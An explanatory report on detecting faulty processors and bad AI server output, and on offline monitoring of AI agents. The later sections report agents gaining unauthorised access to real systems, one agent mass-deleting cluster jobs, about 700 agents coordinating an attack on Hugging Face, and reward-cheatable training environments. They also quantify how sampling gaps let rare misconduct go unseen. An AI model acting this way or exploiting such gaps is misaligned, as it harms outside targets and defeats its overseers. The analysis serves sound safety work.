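| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Machine time | 4 billion seconds in total | 100 million seconds a month |
| Average length of a test | 59 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Share of known bad processors it can find | 93% | 77% |
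| Share that only it finds | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

If Fleetscanner's 4 billion seconds were spread evenly over three years, it used about 110 million seconds a month, roughly as much as Ripple. The two systems therefore differ mainly in how they use the time. Fleetscanner's long tests find faults that a short burst misses, and Ripple finds some faults that appear only when a processor keeps switching between tasks.

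The interval between tests also affects how long a bad processor stays in use. If an operator tests each machine every T days, and each test has an independent chance *d* of catching the fault, a fault that starts at a random time lasts on average

T × (1/d − 1/2) days

If a machine is tested every T days, the first test comes an average of T/2 days after a fault appears, and each miss adds another T days. Meta reported in its summary of this work that Fleetscanner tested a machine about once every 180 days. With a detection rate of 30%, a fault would go undetected for 510 days on average. Testing every 15 days would reduce this to about 43 days. Doubling the detection rate to 60% but still testing every 180 days would reduce it only to 210 days. By 2025, Fleetscanner covered the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, according to Meta (2025).

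The overlap between the two systems gives a rough estimate of how many bad processors both miss. If they found faults independently, there would be about 102 bad processors (93 × 77 / 70) for every 100 they found between them, so they would miss only about 2%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because Ripple's tests are adapted from Fleetscanner's, and a fault that one set of tests cannot trigger will often escape the other too.

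Meta's third system, Hardware Sentinel, looks for unusual patterns of software errors on particular cores instead of running tests. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. If this means it finds 41% more bad machines, the tests miss far more than 2%.

### Doing the same work twice

Tests with known answers take effort to write, and most real programs have no answer that an operator can look up. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a program so that it repeats individual instructions and compares the results, which lets almost any program serve as a test.

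This works because many defects are inconsistent. The same instruction with the same inputs can give a right answer once and a wrong one a moment later, depending on what else the processor has been doing. A defect that always gives the same wrong answer would go undetected, although factory tests are more likely to catch it.

In a trial on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or confirmed to be defective, the method detected 100. The modified tests found 39% more bad servers than the same tests did when they checked only their final results. Eleven servers failed only on programs based on Google's normal work, which could not have been used as tests before.

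The 100 detections don't give a detection rate, because some of the other servers may have been healthy. But the experiments show how hard these faults are to reproduce. For a group of servers, Vavelidou and colleagues took the failing instruction out of its program and ran it alone on each core for 100 hours. Only one server failed. Another failed when the test included a short block of surrounding instructions. Facebook's engineers may therefore have been able to make a 60-line test for their bad core only because its fault was unusually consistent.

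The results also conflict with part of Wang and colleagues' explanation. At Alibaba, tests that failed used the defective instruction far more often than tests that passed. But in 13 of 22 cases at Google, the only test that detected a faulty server was not the one that used the failing instruction most. Running an instruction more often may help, but the instructions before it also matter, so varied programs are probably better tests than long repetitions of one calculation.

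In their most thorough form, ITHICA's arithmetic checks make a program take about 2.2 times as long, so ITHICA is better suited to testing than to normal work. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks programs in production with less overhead. It repeats only the operations that handle users' data, such as storing or retrieving a record, using the same inputs on a different core. If the results differ, it stops the application before the wrong data reach the user. For the rest of the program, which mostly passes data along, it uses simple checksums, which are short codes calculated from the data that change if the data do.

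Orthrus slowed four programs by about 4% on average, whereas running a complete copy on another server roughly doubled their running time. When it had too few spare cores to check everything, it prioritized operations it had not checked recently. It detected 87% of data corruptions with one core for checking, 91% with two and 96% with four.

The researchers measured those rates by injecting errors based on the faults Alibaba reported. Real faults may be harder to catch by sampling. Orthrus is designed on the assumption that an operation that has passed several checks will probably keep working, but Vavelidou and colleagues found that a bad instruction often works correctly in over 99% of the places where a program uses it.

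Two cores could also make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely, but about half of the faulty processors at Alibaba had defects in every core, and errors in a given test tended to change the same bits. Repeating the work on a different processor would be safer, though it would take longer.

### Crashes on the same machine

Google runs a database called Spanner, which handles over a billion queries a second. Bacon (2022), in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System*, explains how Spanner's engineers noticed bad processors. An engineer investigates every crash of a Spanner server. Software bugs usually leave similar traces on many machines, but the team began to find crashes that had nothing in common except that they happened on the same machine.

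Repeated crashes can be strong evidence that a machine is bad, even when a single crash is weak evidence. Suppose a fleet of a million machines includes 1,000 bad ones, each of which crashes at least twice a year, while a healthy machine has an unexplained crash once every 100 years on average. About 10,000 healthy machines will crash at least once in a year, so only 9% of the machines that crash will be bad. But only about 50 healthy machines will crash more than once, so about 95% of the machines with repeated crashes will be bad.

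Spanner's engineers sometimes combine events that are months apart. A checksum failure and an operating system crash nine months earlier may be enough to condemn a machine. Checksum failures and crashes concentrated on one core are especially strong evidence.

At first, Google's repair process often returned bad machines to the fleet because they passed the normal tests. The engineers called these machines "recidivists", and Google changed its procedures to remove them permanently.

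Spanner also audits each database, normally once a week, by comparing the copies it keeps in at least three data centres. If one copy differs, an operator deletes the damaged part and rebuilds it from the others. An error can last up to a week before the audit finds it, and the audit may miss an error that new data have overwritten.

Bacon's model of a single bad chip gives a surprising result. Let *K* be the number of detected errors that Google needs before removing the chip. Let *v* be the share of its faults that cause a detectable error, and *u* the share that silently corrupt Spanner's data. Finally, let *H* be the share of processor time used by programs that can reveal errors, and *Q* the share used by Spanner. The expected number of silent corruptions before removal is

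K × (u / v) × (Q / H)

In this model, the average number of results a chip corrupts before Google removes it doesn't depend on its fault rate. A chip that fails ten times as often corrupts data ten times as fast, but Google removes it in a tenth of the time. If Google removes a chip after three detected errors, detectable errors are ten times as common as silent ones, and Spanner is the only program running, the chip will corrupt 0.3 results on average. Adding checks that double the ratio of detectable to silent errors halves this number. The model doesn't apply to chips whose faults are so rare that Google retires them for age first, and for those chips a lower fault rate does mean fewer corruptions.

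Engineers can also blame hardware too readily. Bacon says that bugs have reached production in Spanner because engineers mistook a very rare software failure for silent data corruption.

### Why AI training is vulnerable

Companies train large AI models on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. The GPUs work in step and repeatedly combine their results, so one faulty GPU can affect the entire job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs, or about one failure per GPU every five years. At that rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 27 minutes.

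Most of these failures are obvious because they stop the job. Meta estimates that silent data corruption affects about one accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) in 1,000. If the faults were random, a job on 16,000 GPUs would have about 16 bad ones, and the chance of having none would be about one in 9 million.

A silent fault can produce a NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. Calculations that include a NaN normally give another NaN, so it soon spreads to the whole cluster. Other faults slightly change the gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model. Training then appears to continue normally, and Meta says the effects may take weeks or months to notice.

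*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy servers with training on servers that a cloud provider had removed for silent errors. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but models trained on the bad servers ended up with different internal values, and some had sudden jumps in training error.

Meta's engineers can find the source of a NaN by repeating a few training steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines. If the fault appears every time, halving the group ten times will find one bad machine among 1,024. If it appears only 90% of the time and the engineers test just one half in each round, they have only about a 60% chance of finding the bad machine, because one missed error sends them to the wrong half. Testing both halves avoids this, because if neither half fails, the engineers know to repeat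 the round.

Checks during training can catch errors sooner. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) describes AEGIS, which uses a check that takes little compute to look for possible corruption and a second check to confirm it. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86%. At that rate, AEGIS would detect an incident about every five days on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. The number it missed is unknown.

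*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a way to limit the damage from a bad GPU without finding it. The method looks for changes to the model that are likely to disrupt training and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This can help if the error doesn't recur, but the faulty GPU stays in the cluster and may cause more errors. The experiments used only one GPU.

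New kinds of hardware can bring new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta had to resolve silent data corruption, among other problems, after adding AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA ones. The rate of failed training runs has more than halved from its peak. Across tens of models trained on both companies' chips, the final training errors differed by no more than 0.3%. These results are reassuring about the fleet as a whole, but an average over thousands of GPUs could easily hide a few that occasionally compute wrongly.

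### Comparing machines in a training job

Machines in the same training job do nearly the same work, so their processor use, network traffic and other measurements should be similar. ByteDance's Minder uses this to find faulty machines. For each kind of measurement, a small neural network removes random noise. Minder then calculates how much each machine's measurements differ from the others' and raises an alarm if the same machine remains the outlier for several minutes.

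ByteDance reported in 2025 that it had used Minder for more than a year on jobs with up to thousands of machines. Its precision was 90%, and it found about 88% of the faults. Precision can be this high partly because faults are common, at about two a day in a large job, and because a healthy machine seldom behaves differently from the others for long when they all run the same program. But a GPU that produces wrong numbers at normal speed will look like those in the other machines, so this method cannot detect most silent data corruption.

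A slow machine is easier to find than one that computes wrongly, but it can delay a whole job because the other machines have to wait for it. If one server in 1,000 takes 10% longer, the entire job may take nearly 10% longer. *GUARD* (2026) points out that existing health checks mainly test whether a server works correctly and often miss one that has become slow. Its system monitors speed during training and tests servers outside training jobs.

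Some machines fail repeatedly but pass the checks after each repair. Meta's engineers, who call these machines "lemon nodes", looked for them in two research clusters with about 24,000 GPUs, using each server's history of failed jobs, hardware errors and repair tickets. They identified 40, about 1.3% of the servers, with over 85% accuracy. After Meta dealt with these servers, the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

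A few bad servers can affect so many large jobs because each job uses many servers. With eight GPUs per server, a 512-GPU job needs 64 of them. If 1.3% of the servers are lemons and the job gets its servers at random, it has about a 57% chance of including at least one.

### Servers that give worse answers

AI servers can also give bad answers when their processors work perfectly. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three software and configuration faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September:

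- From 5 August, its system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August increased the number, and in the worst hour it reached 16%.
- From 25 August, an incorrect setting on some servers occasionally made Claude choose very unlikely tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). Some users who wrote in English received answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them.
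- A software update on the same day exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. As a result, the servers sometimes left out the most likely token when choosing what to write next.

The compiler bug was as erratic as many processor faults. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

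Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults had different symptoms on different types of hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems.

The first fault would have been hard to detect in an average score even without these difficulties. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and a healthy model gets 80% right. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and half of those answers lose a mark, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points. Random variation alone typically changes the score by about 1.3 points. Reducing that variation to 0.2 points would take about 40,000 questions.

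Testing each group of servers separately would make the fault much easier to find. On the wrong servers, half the answers would lose a mark, so even 50 questions would show a large drop. Averages also didn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong type of server, it tended to send that user's later requests there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

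Anthropic said it would run more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added tests for unexpected characters.

### Checking answers against a trusted server

An operator can also check a server's ordinary output by repeating the calculation on a trusted server. Simply comparing the two answers doesn't work, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Even with the same random numbers, tiny rounding differences can change a token, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

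Token-DiFR, a method published in 2025, solves both problems. The server shares the seed that determines its random numbers. For each token in the server's answer, the reference calculates which token it would have produced after the same preceding text, so one early difference doesn't make all the later tokens count as errors. A healthy server's output still differs from the reference's occasionally, but a faulty server's should differ more often or by larger amounts.

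The method was tested on simulated bugs and on models with less precise internal numbers. Using 300 tokens of output, it could distinguish a model that used 4-bit numbers from the correct one with an area under the ROC curve above 0.999. That is very good, but the area alone doesn't give the false-positive rate at a useful threshold.

Longer samples can lower that rate. Suppose that a healthy server disagrees with the reference on 2% of tokens and a faulty one on 5%, and that the disagreements are independent. Flagging servers with at least 39 disagreements in a sample of 1,000 tokens would catch about 95% of faulty ones and flag roughly 1 in 10,000 healthy ones. An operator could check a small random share of each server's answers and add up the disagreements over time.

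Checking more tokens doesn't help with healthy servers that consistently differ from the reference, perhaps because they use another type of chip. The operator would need to measure the normal rate of disagreement for each chip type. The reference must also be free of the fault. If it had used the same chips and compiler as Anthropic's affected servers, it might have produced the same wrong answers.

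## Monitoring AI agents for rare misconduct

Comparing a server with a trusted one can show that it is running a model correctly, but the model may still do something it shouldn't. An AI agent on healthy hardware can delete files that its user told it to leave alone, or break into a computer unrelated to its task. Finding such misconduct requires reading the agents' records, which are far too numerous for people to read. AI developers therefore use other AI models as monitors, and their staff check only some of what the monitors flag.

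Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor reads a record after the agent has acted. Offline monitoring can't stop the first bad action, but may reveal it in time for staff to undo the damage and prevent a repeat.

### From an agent's record to a reviewer

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it monitors the agents that its own staff use. A record goes through five steps:

1. The company samples the agents' output. It takes every completion with extended thinking (reasoning that the model writes out before it answers or acts) from the most common agent programs, and smaller shares of other output.
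2. One monitor reads single completions. It flags about 1.2% of them.
3. A second monitor reads exchanges. It checks everything that the first monitor flagged, along with samples of its own, and flags about 1% of internal traffic.
4. A filter removes common kinds of false alarm, which discards 95% of the second monitor's flags. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying of the rest and sends about 30 summaries a week to a researcher.
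5. Researchers read about 50 agent records a week and escalate any that need it.

If a record shows something strange, staff report it on the company's internal chat and decide how much effort to put into investigating. After investigating, they may reverse what the agent did, look for similar actions by other agents, or change how the company trains its models.

### From a million transcripts to 500

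Anthropic's figures give the share of traffic that each stage discards, but not the number of transcripts or how many of them are bad. Suppose there are a million transcripts, ten of which contain serious misconduct, and the monitor judges each transcript once and catches 90% of the bad ones. With Anthropic's rates for the other steps, and assuming the filter keeps four out of five bad transcripts, the expected numbers are:

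| Stage | Transcripts | Bad ones | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| Left after the filter | 500 | 7.2 | 1.4% |

A transcript still flagged after both stages is about 1,400 times as likely to be bad as a random one, but about 493 of the 500 remaining flags are false. Researchers reading 50 transcripts a week would need ten weeks to get through them all. If the million transcripts came from a single week and the researchers chose 50 of the 500 at random, they would find at least one real case in about half of all weeks. They would do much better if the summarising tool usually ranked the real cases near the top, so its ranking could matter as much as the monitor's detection rate.

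The filter's detection rate is the least certain number in this example because it comes from a test by Anthropic in which the filter caught four of only five injected transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 28% to 99%, so the 500 remaining flags could contain about three to nine real cases. Anthropic also said that it often updated the filter without measuring the effect on detection, so the estimate may not have applied for long.

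Among real incidents, Anthropic's pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions by Claude Mythos Preview, and some cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It didn't surface the two accidental mass deletions of cluster jobs, though Anthropic would have liked it to.

The example also underestimates false alarms because it applies the 1% error rate to whole transcripts, while the monitor checks individual exchanges. If it reads 25 exchanges from each transcript and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag about 22% of healthy transcripts at least once. The million transcripts would then produce about 220,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

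### Tests of the monitors

Anthropic tested the monitors on several kinds of staged misconduct. The monitor that reads completions flagged 96% of conversations in the SHADE-Arena test, but only 72% of single completions written by a model that Anthropic had prompted to play a misbehaving AI. The tests used different material, but a conversation also gives the monitor more chances to flag misconduct. If it independently had a 72% chance of flagging each bad completion, it would have a 98% chance of flagging at least one of three.

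A change to the second monitor shows how detection trades off against false alarms. The monitor at first gave its verdict immediately, but Anthropic then switched to a version that reasons before deciding. The detection rate rose from 70% to 93% on 69 test transcripts in which an agent had achieved a side objective that the monitor was supposed to notice. The share of real traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%, although the agents' work may have changed between the two measurements.

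In the example of a million transcripts, this change would add about 7,000 flags and catch about two more bad transcripts. That wouldn't justify the extra work if people had to read all the added flags, but this is a two-stage screen, and an AI filter reads them first. The new version did worse on one test, which used seven real transcripts the company had collected because of reckless behaviour or a security risk. The old version flagged six of them and the new one flagged five.

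These tests share the weakness of all injected cases, since nobody knows whether real misconduct would look like the staged kind.

### What sampling misses

A monitor can't flag what it never reads. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's monitoring again. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises it, the share of output that the monitors read varied from all of it to one part in 5,000. The last column below assumes that an agent takes ten bad actions of the kind in that row, that the monitor samples each one independently, and that it flags 90% of the bad actions it reads:

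| Output | Share read | Chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking from common agent programs | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 37% |
| Exchanges in which common coding agents take actions with real effects | 25% | 92% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 1.8% |
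| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% |

If the monitor reads a share *s* of actions and flags a share *D* of the bad ones it reads, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad actions is

1 − (1 − sD)<sup>n</sup>

At a 25% sampling rate, an agent would have to take about nine bad actions for the chance of catching it to reach 90%. It would have to take about 1,300 at 0.2% and about 13,000 at 0.02%. Improving the monitor hardly helps at the lower rates. With 0.2% sampling, perfect detection would raise the chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions from 1.8% to 2.0%.

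Sampling individual exchanges is much better than sampling whole transcripts at catching misconduct that is repeated within a transcript. If Anthropic read a quarter of its transcripts in full, an agent whose ten bad actions were all in one transcript would have a 75% chance of escaping notice. Reading a quarter of the exchanges in every transcript would reduce that chance to 8%.

The 92% figure is too high if the monitor's misses are correlated. Suppose the monitor always detects 90% of the kinds of misconduct and never detects the other 10%. An agent that repeats the same kind of misconduct ten times has an 85% chance of being caught at 25% sampling, and only a 90% chance even if the monitor reads everything.

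### Does misconduct repeat?

Repeated misconduct is much easier to catch than a single act, which at 25% sampling and 90% detection has only a 22.5% chance of being flagged. In its April account, Anthropic argued that a model that took a seriously harmful action once would probably do so again. Suppose a model has *n* opportunities and takes each with probability *p*, independently. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, and even then it is only

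(1 − 1/n)<sup>n−1</sup>

This approaches 37% as *n* grows, so for large *n* there is always at least a 63% chance that the model either never acts or acts at least twice.

However, that 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never acts, which leaves nothing to catch. The chance of two or more actions is only 26%. If the model acts at all, there is a 58% chance that it acts exactly once. That share rises as misconduct gets rarer, reaching 95% when the average is 0.1 bad actions over all the opportunities. Among cases with any misconduct, repetition is more likely than not only when the average is above about 1.26.

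The argument is stronger for a whole fleet, because *n* then counts every agent's opportunities. A model that misbehaves once in a million opportunities will do so about 100 times in 100 million. But many of these incidents may happen before the monitor catches one, which would be too late if any of them did irreversible damage.

### An agent that nobody was monitoring

According to the blog summary of the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which the monitors didn't cover either. One of those deleted a large number of jobs, and the incident came to light because people noticed the deletion.

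Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The gap in monitoring made the incident harder to explain as well as to detect.

Waiting for damage, like other passive monitoring, misses agents that do something wrong without causing noticeable problems. If the agent had copied sensitive files instead of deleting jobs, perhaps nobody would have known.

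Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It also described a gap in monitoring evaluations, the tests that developers run on models before release. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

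### Searching 133 million old exchanges

A developer that discovers a gap in its monitoring can search the stored records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which lasted eleven months. It involved about 50,000 people working for outside companies that provide human feedback on Claude's answers. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

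Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the transcripts the company still had for misuse by people. Misconduct by agents is a different concern, but the search problem is the same. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

Sonnet 5 flagged so few of the many exchanges that human review was easy, but the result means little without the detection rate. If Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of flagging each dangerous transcript, it would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. If its chance was only 10%, there would have to be 29 dangerous transcripts for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic argues that the result is reassuring because real help with a biological weapon would require repeated conversations over weeks, which would give the classifier many chances. That is reasonable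 if the stored transcripts cover those weeks and the classifier doesn't make the same mistake each time.

Some customers' misuse also becomes visible only when many requests are examined together over time. Anthropic has caught several attackers using stolen accounts or access keys only in this way, and is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. In the coverage formula, deleting the records immediately means that the number of actions a later search can examine is zero.

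### Three incidents in 141,000 runs

In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that one of these incidents consisted of four separate runs, so six runs were involved in total, or about 1 in 23,500.

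The first count was also incomplete, because the search missed the fourth incident. That incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the exact number of runs as 141,006 and objects that Anthropic noticed the intrusions only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a serious problem for any argument that the company would have noticed widespread misconduct. It applies less directly to monitoring staff agents, because the intrusions happened in tests that this monitoring mostly didn't cover. Still, a company may be wrong about which parts of its fleet it needs to watch.

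The later search of about 481 million transcripts found seven runs with an intrusion across all four incidents, or about 1 in 69 million. Runs in the July search were therefore almost 3,000 times as likely to contain one. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,400 false alarms in the July search and 4.8 million in the later one.

In some situations, misconduct isn't rare. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to the blog summary, agents took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet in ten of these runs, or about 1 in 12. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. When Anthropic recreated parts of its own incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

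An overall misconduct rate such as 1 in 69 million reflects how often agents meet a dangerous situation more than what they do in one. If a company runs more tests that put agents in such situations, or customers give agents similar tasks, that rate could rise a thousandfold without any change to the model. The most useful transcripts to monitor are those in which an agent has both the opportunity and a reason to misbehave, even if they make up a tiny share of traffic.

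Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three, and new offline monitors would have caught all but the one involving Mythos 5. Catching two of three incidents is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it made these changes, so new kinds of misconduct may be harder to catch.

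### What reviewers do with a correct flag

Human reviewers can also miss real cases. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for faults such as rewards that a model can earn by cheating. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer than necessary.

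Those faults weren't rare. During a month-long freeze on changes in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and returned them to the mix only after fixing them. Before the freeze, problems had been appearing faster than staff could handle them. If reviewers can overlook faults that affect one environment in ten, they may well overlook misconduct when only one flag in 70 is real, as in the worked example. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

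No published test measures how often the researchers who read agent records recognise misconduct. The closest evidence in computer security is a test by Moosmann and colleagues, in which professional analysts judged real attacks correctly 19 times out of 24 (79%). If Anthropic's researchers did equally well, the chance of confirming a single bad action would be about 14% (25% for sampling × 90% for the monitor × 80% for the filter × 79% for the reviewer). Flags that reviewers never have time to read would lower it further.

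### Can outsiders check the figures?

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that what Anthropic and OpenAI publish isn't enough for outsiders to assess how well this monitoring works. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring. Google and Meta also use AI agents internally. All four companies took part in the pilot assessment described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

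GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag staged misconduct, but not how often those cases get through the rest of the pipeline to a person. The criticism is right in substance but slightly too strong, since Anthropic did publish the result for the five injected transcripts. Still, five cases are far too few, and Anthropic ran no similar test of the filter that handles the first monitor's flags.

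OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misconduct. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, and employees notice the ten most blatant cases. A monitor that catches those ten and only 30 of the other 90 has flagged everything the employees flagged, but it has caught only 40% of the misconduct. The result does rule out a monitor that misses blatant cases. The evidence would be more informative if OpenAI also had people check a random sample of transcripts that the monitor didn't flag.

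GovAI recommends that companies publish four numbers: the share of output they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of staged cases that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an action and its detection. It also asks them to make staged cases resemble the misconduct the companies worry about.

Multiplying the first three numbers would give a rough detection rate for a single bad action, like the 14% above. The list should also include the false-positive rate, or at least the number of flags that reach reviewers, because a company could get nearly every staged case to a reviewer by passing on far more flags than its staff could properly read.

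Outsiders can learn more if a company shows them unpublished information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

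The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. Even so, their finding is a reason to think calculations from the published figures, including the seven real cases among 500 flags, are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic.

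### Why copies of a model fail together

Thousands of agents may be running the same model. Their outputs vary because the model chooses words partly at random, but they have the same training and weaknesses, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave will often lead others to misbehave too. A fault in the model is present in every copy, whereas most of the processors in the previous section are healthy even when a few are defective.

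In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs that were isolated from each other. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target in the exercise, and the model assumed that the company was part of the test. If intrusions had occurred independently in 1 of every 23,500 runs, four attacks on the same company would have been extremely unlikely.

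Agents that can communicate may also influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 used a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They were running on several different models, so a fault in one model can't be the whole explanation. The agents also had similar tasks, and METR found that they coordinated much of their work.

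When agents tend to fail together, a period without misconduct is weaker evidence that they are safe. In a fleet of 10,000 agents where an average of one in 1,000 misbehaves each day, independent failures would produce about ten cases a day, and a day without any would occur only about once in 60 years. Suppose instead that all the agents behave well on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day a change in their instructions or surroundings makes 1,000 of them misbehave. The average is still ten cases a day, but a 30-day trial would have a 74% chance of finding none.

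Once it has begun, a mass failure is easier to detect than misconduct by a single agent. Suppose a monitor reads a random 0.2% of actions and flags 90% of the bad ones it reads. If 1,000 agents each take one bad action, the monitor has an 83% chance of catching at least one. If only one agent does, the chance is 0.18%.

The number of flags can also reveal a mass failure before anyone has confirmed a case. Suppose the monitor judges 100,000 transcripts a day and flags 1% of them, with independent false alarms. The daily count will usually be within about 60 of 1,000. If 700 agents join an attack and the monitor flags 90% of them, the count will rise by 630, far more than chance would explain. But a harmless change can have a similar effect. The share of traffic that Anthropic's second monitor flagged more than tripled after the company changed the monitor and its agents' work evolved. Staff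 would therefore still have to read some of the newly flagged transcripts to find the cause of a rise.

Reviewers faced with 700 flagged transcripts should first group those that involve the same task, target or tool. They could then read a few from each group and treat the 700 flags as one incident. Reading every transcript would take 14 weeks at 50 a week. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

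One confirmed case should also change where the monitors look. The chance that a random transcript contains the same misconduct may be one in millions, but for another copy of the model in the same situation as the confirmed case, it could be as high as the 80% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5 in its simulation. If the chance is that high, a developer has good reason to stop the other copies at once and read every record from similar tasks, whatever the normal sampling rate.

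The monitors may also share weaknesses, especially if they are copies of one model or related to the agents they watch. In a few small tests, Anthropic gave a Claude model the chance to overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing worrying. It cautioned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model had done most of the grading. Adding a monitor from a different model family would help if it makes different mistakes. A developer can check this by running both monitors on the same staged cases and counting the ones they both miss.

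## Estimating AI failure rates too low to observe

A monitor's precision depends on how often agents misbehave, and a developer may have to estimate that rate before anyone has seen an agent misbehave. If a model fails on 1 query in 10 million and answers a billion queries a day, it fails about 100 times a day. But by the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

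*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) says that measuring a failure rate p takes about p/ε² tests, where ε is the acceptable standard error. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10 million with a standard error of a tenth of that would take a billion tests. A large AI service can receive that many queries in a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT.

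The failure rate is the base rate in the precision formula. The table below assumes a billion answers a day and a monitor that reads them all, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one healthy answer in a million:

| Failure rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

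If the estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected precision is wrong by nearly as much. Such an estimate may still be good enough to decide whether to run the search, but not how many reviewers to hire.

### One query or all traffic

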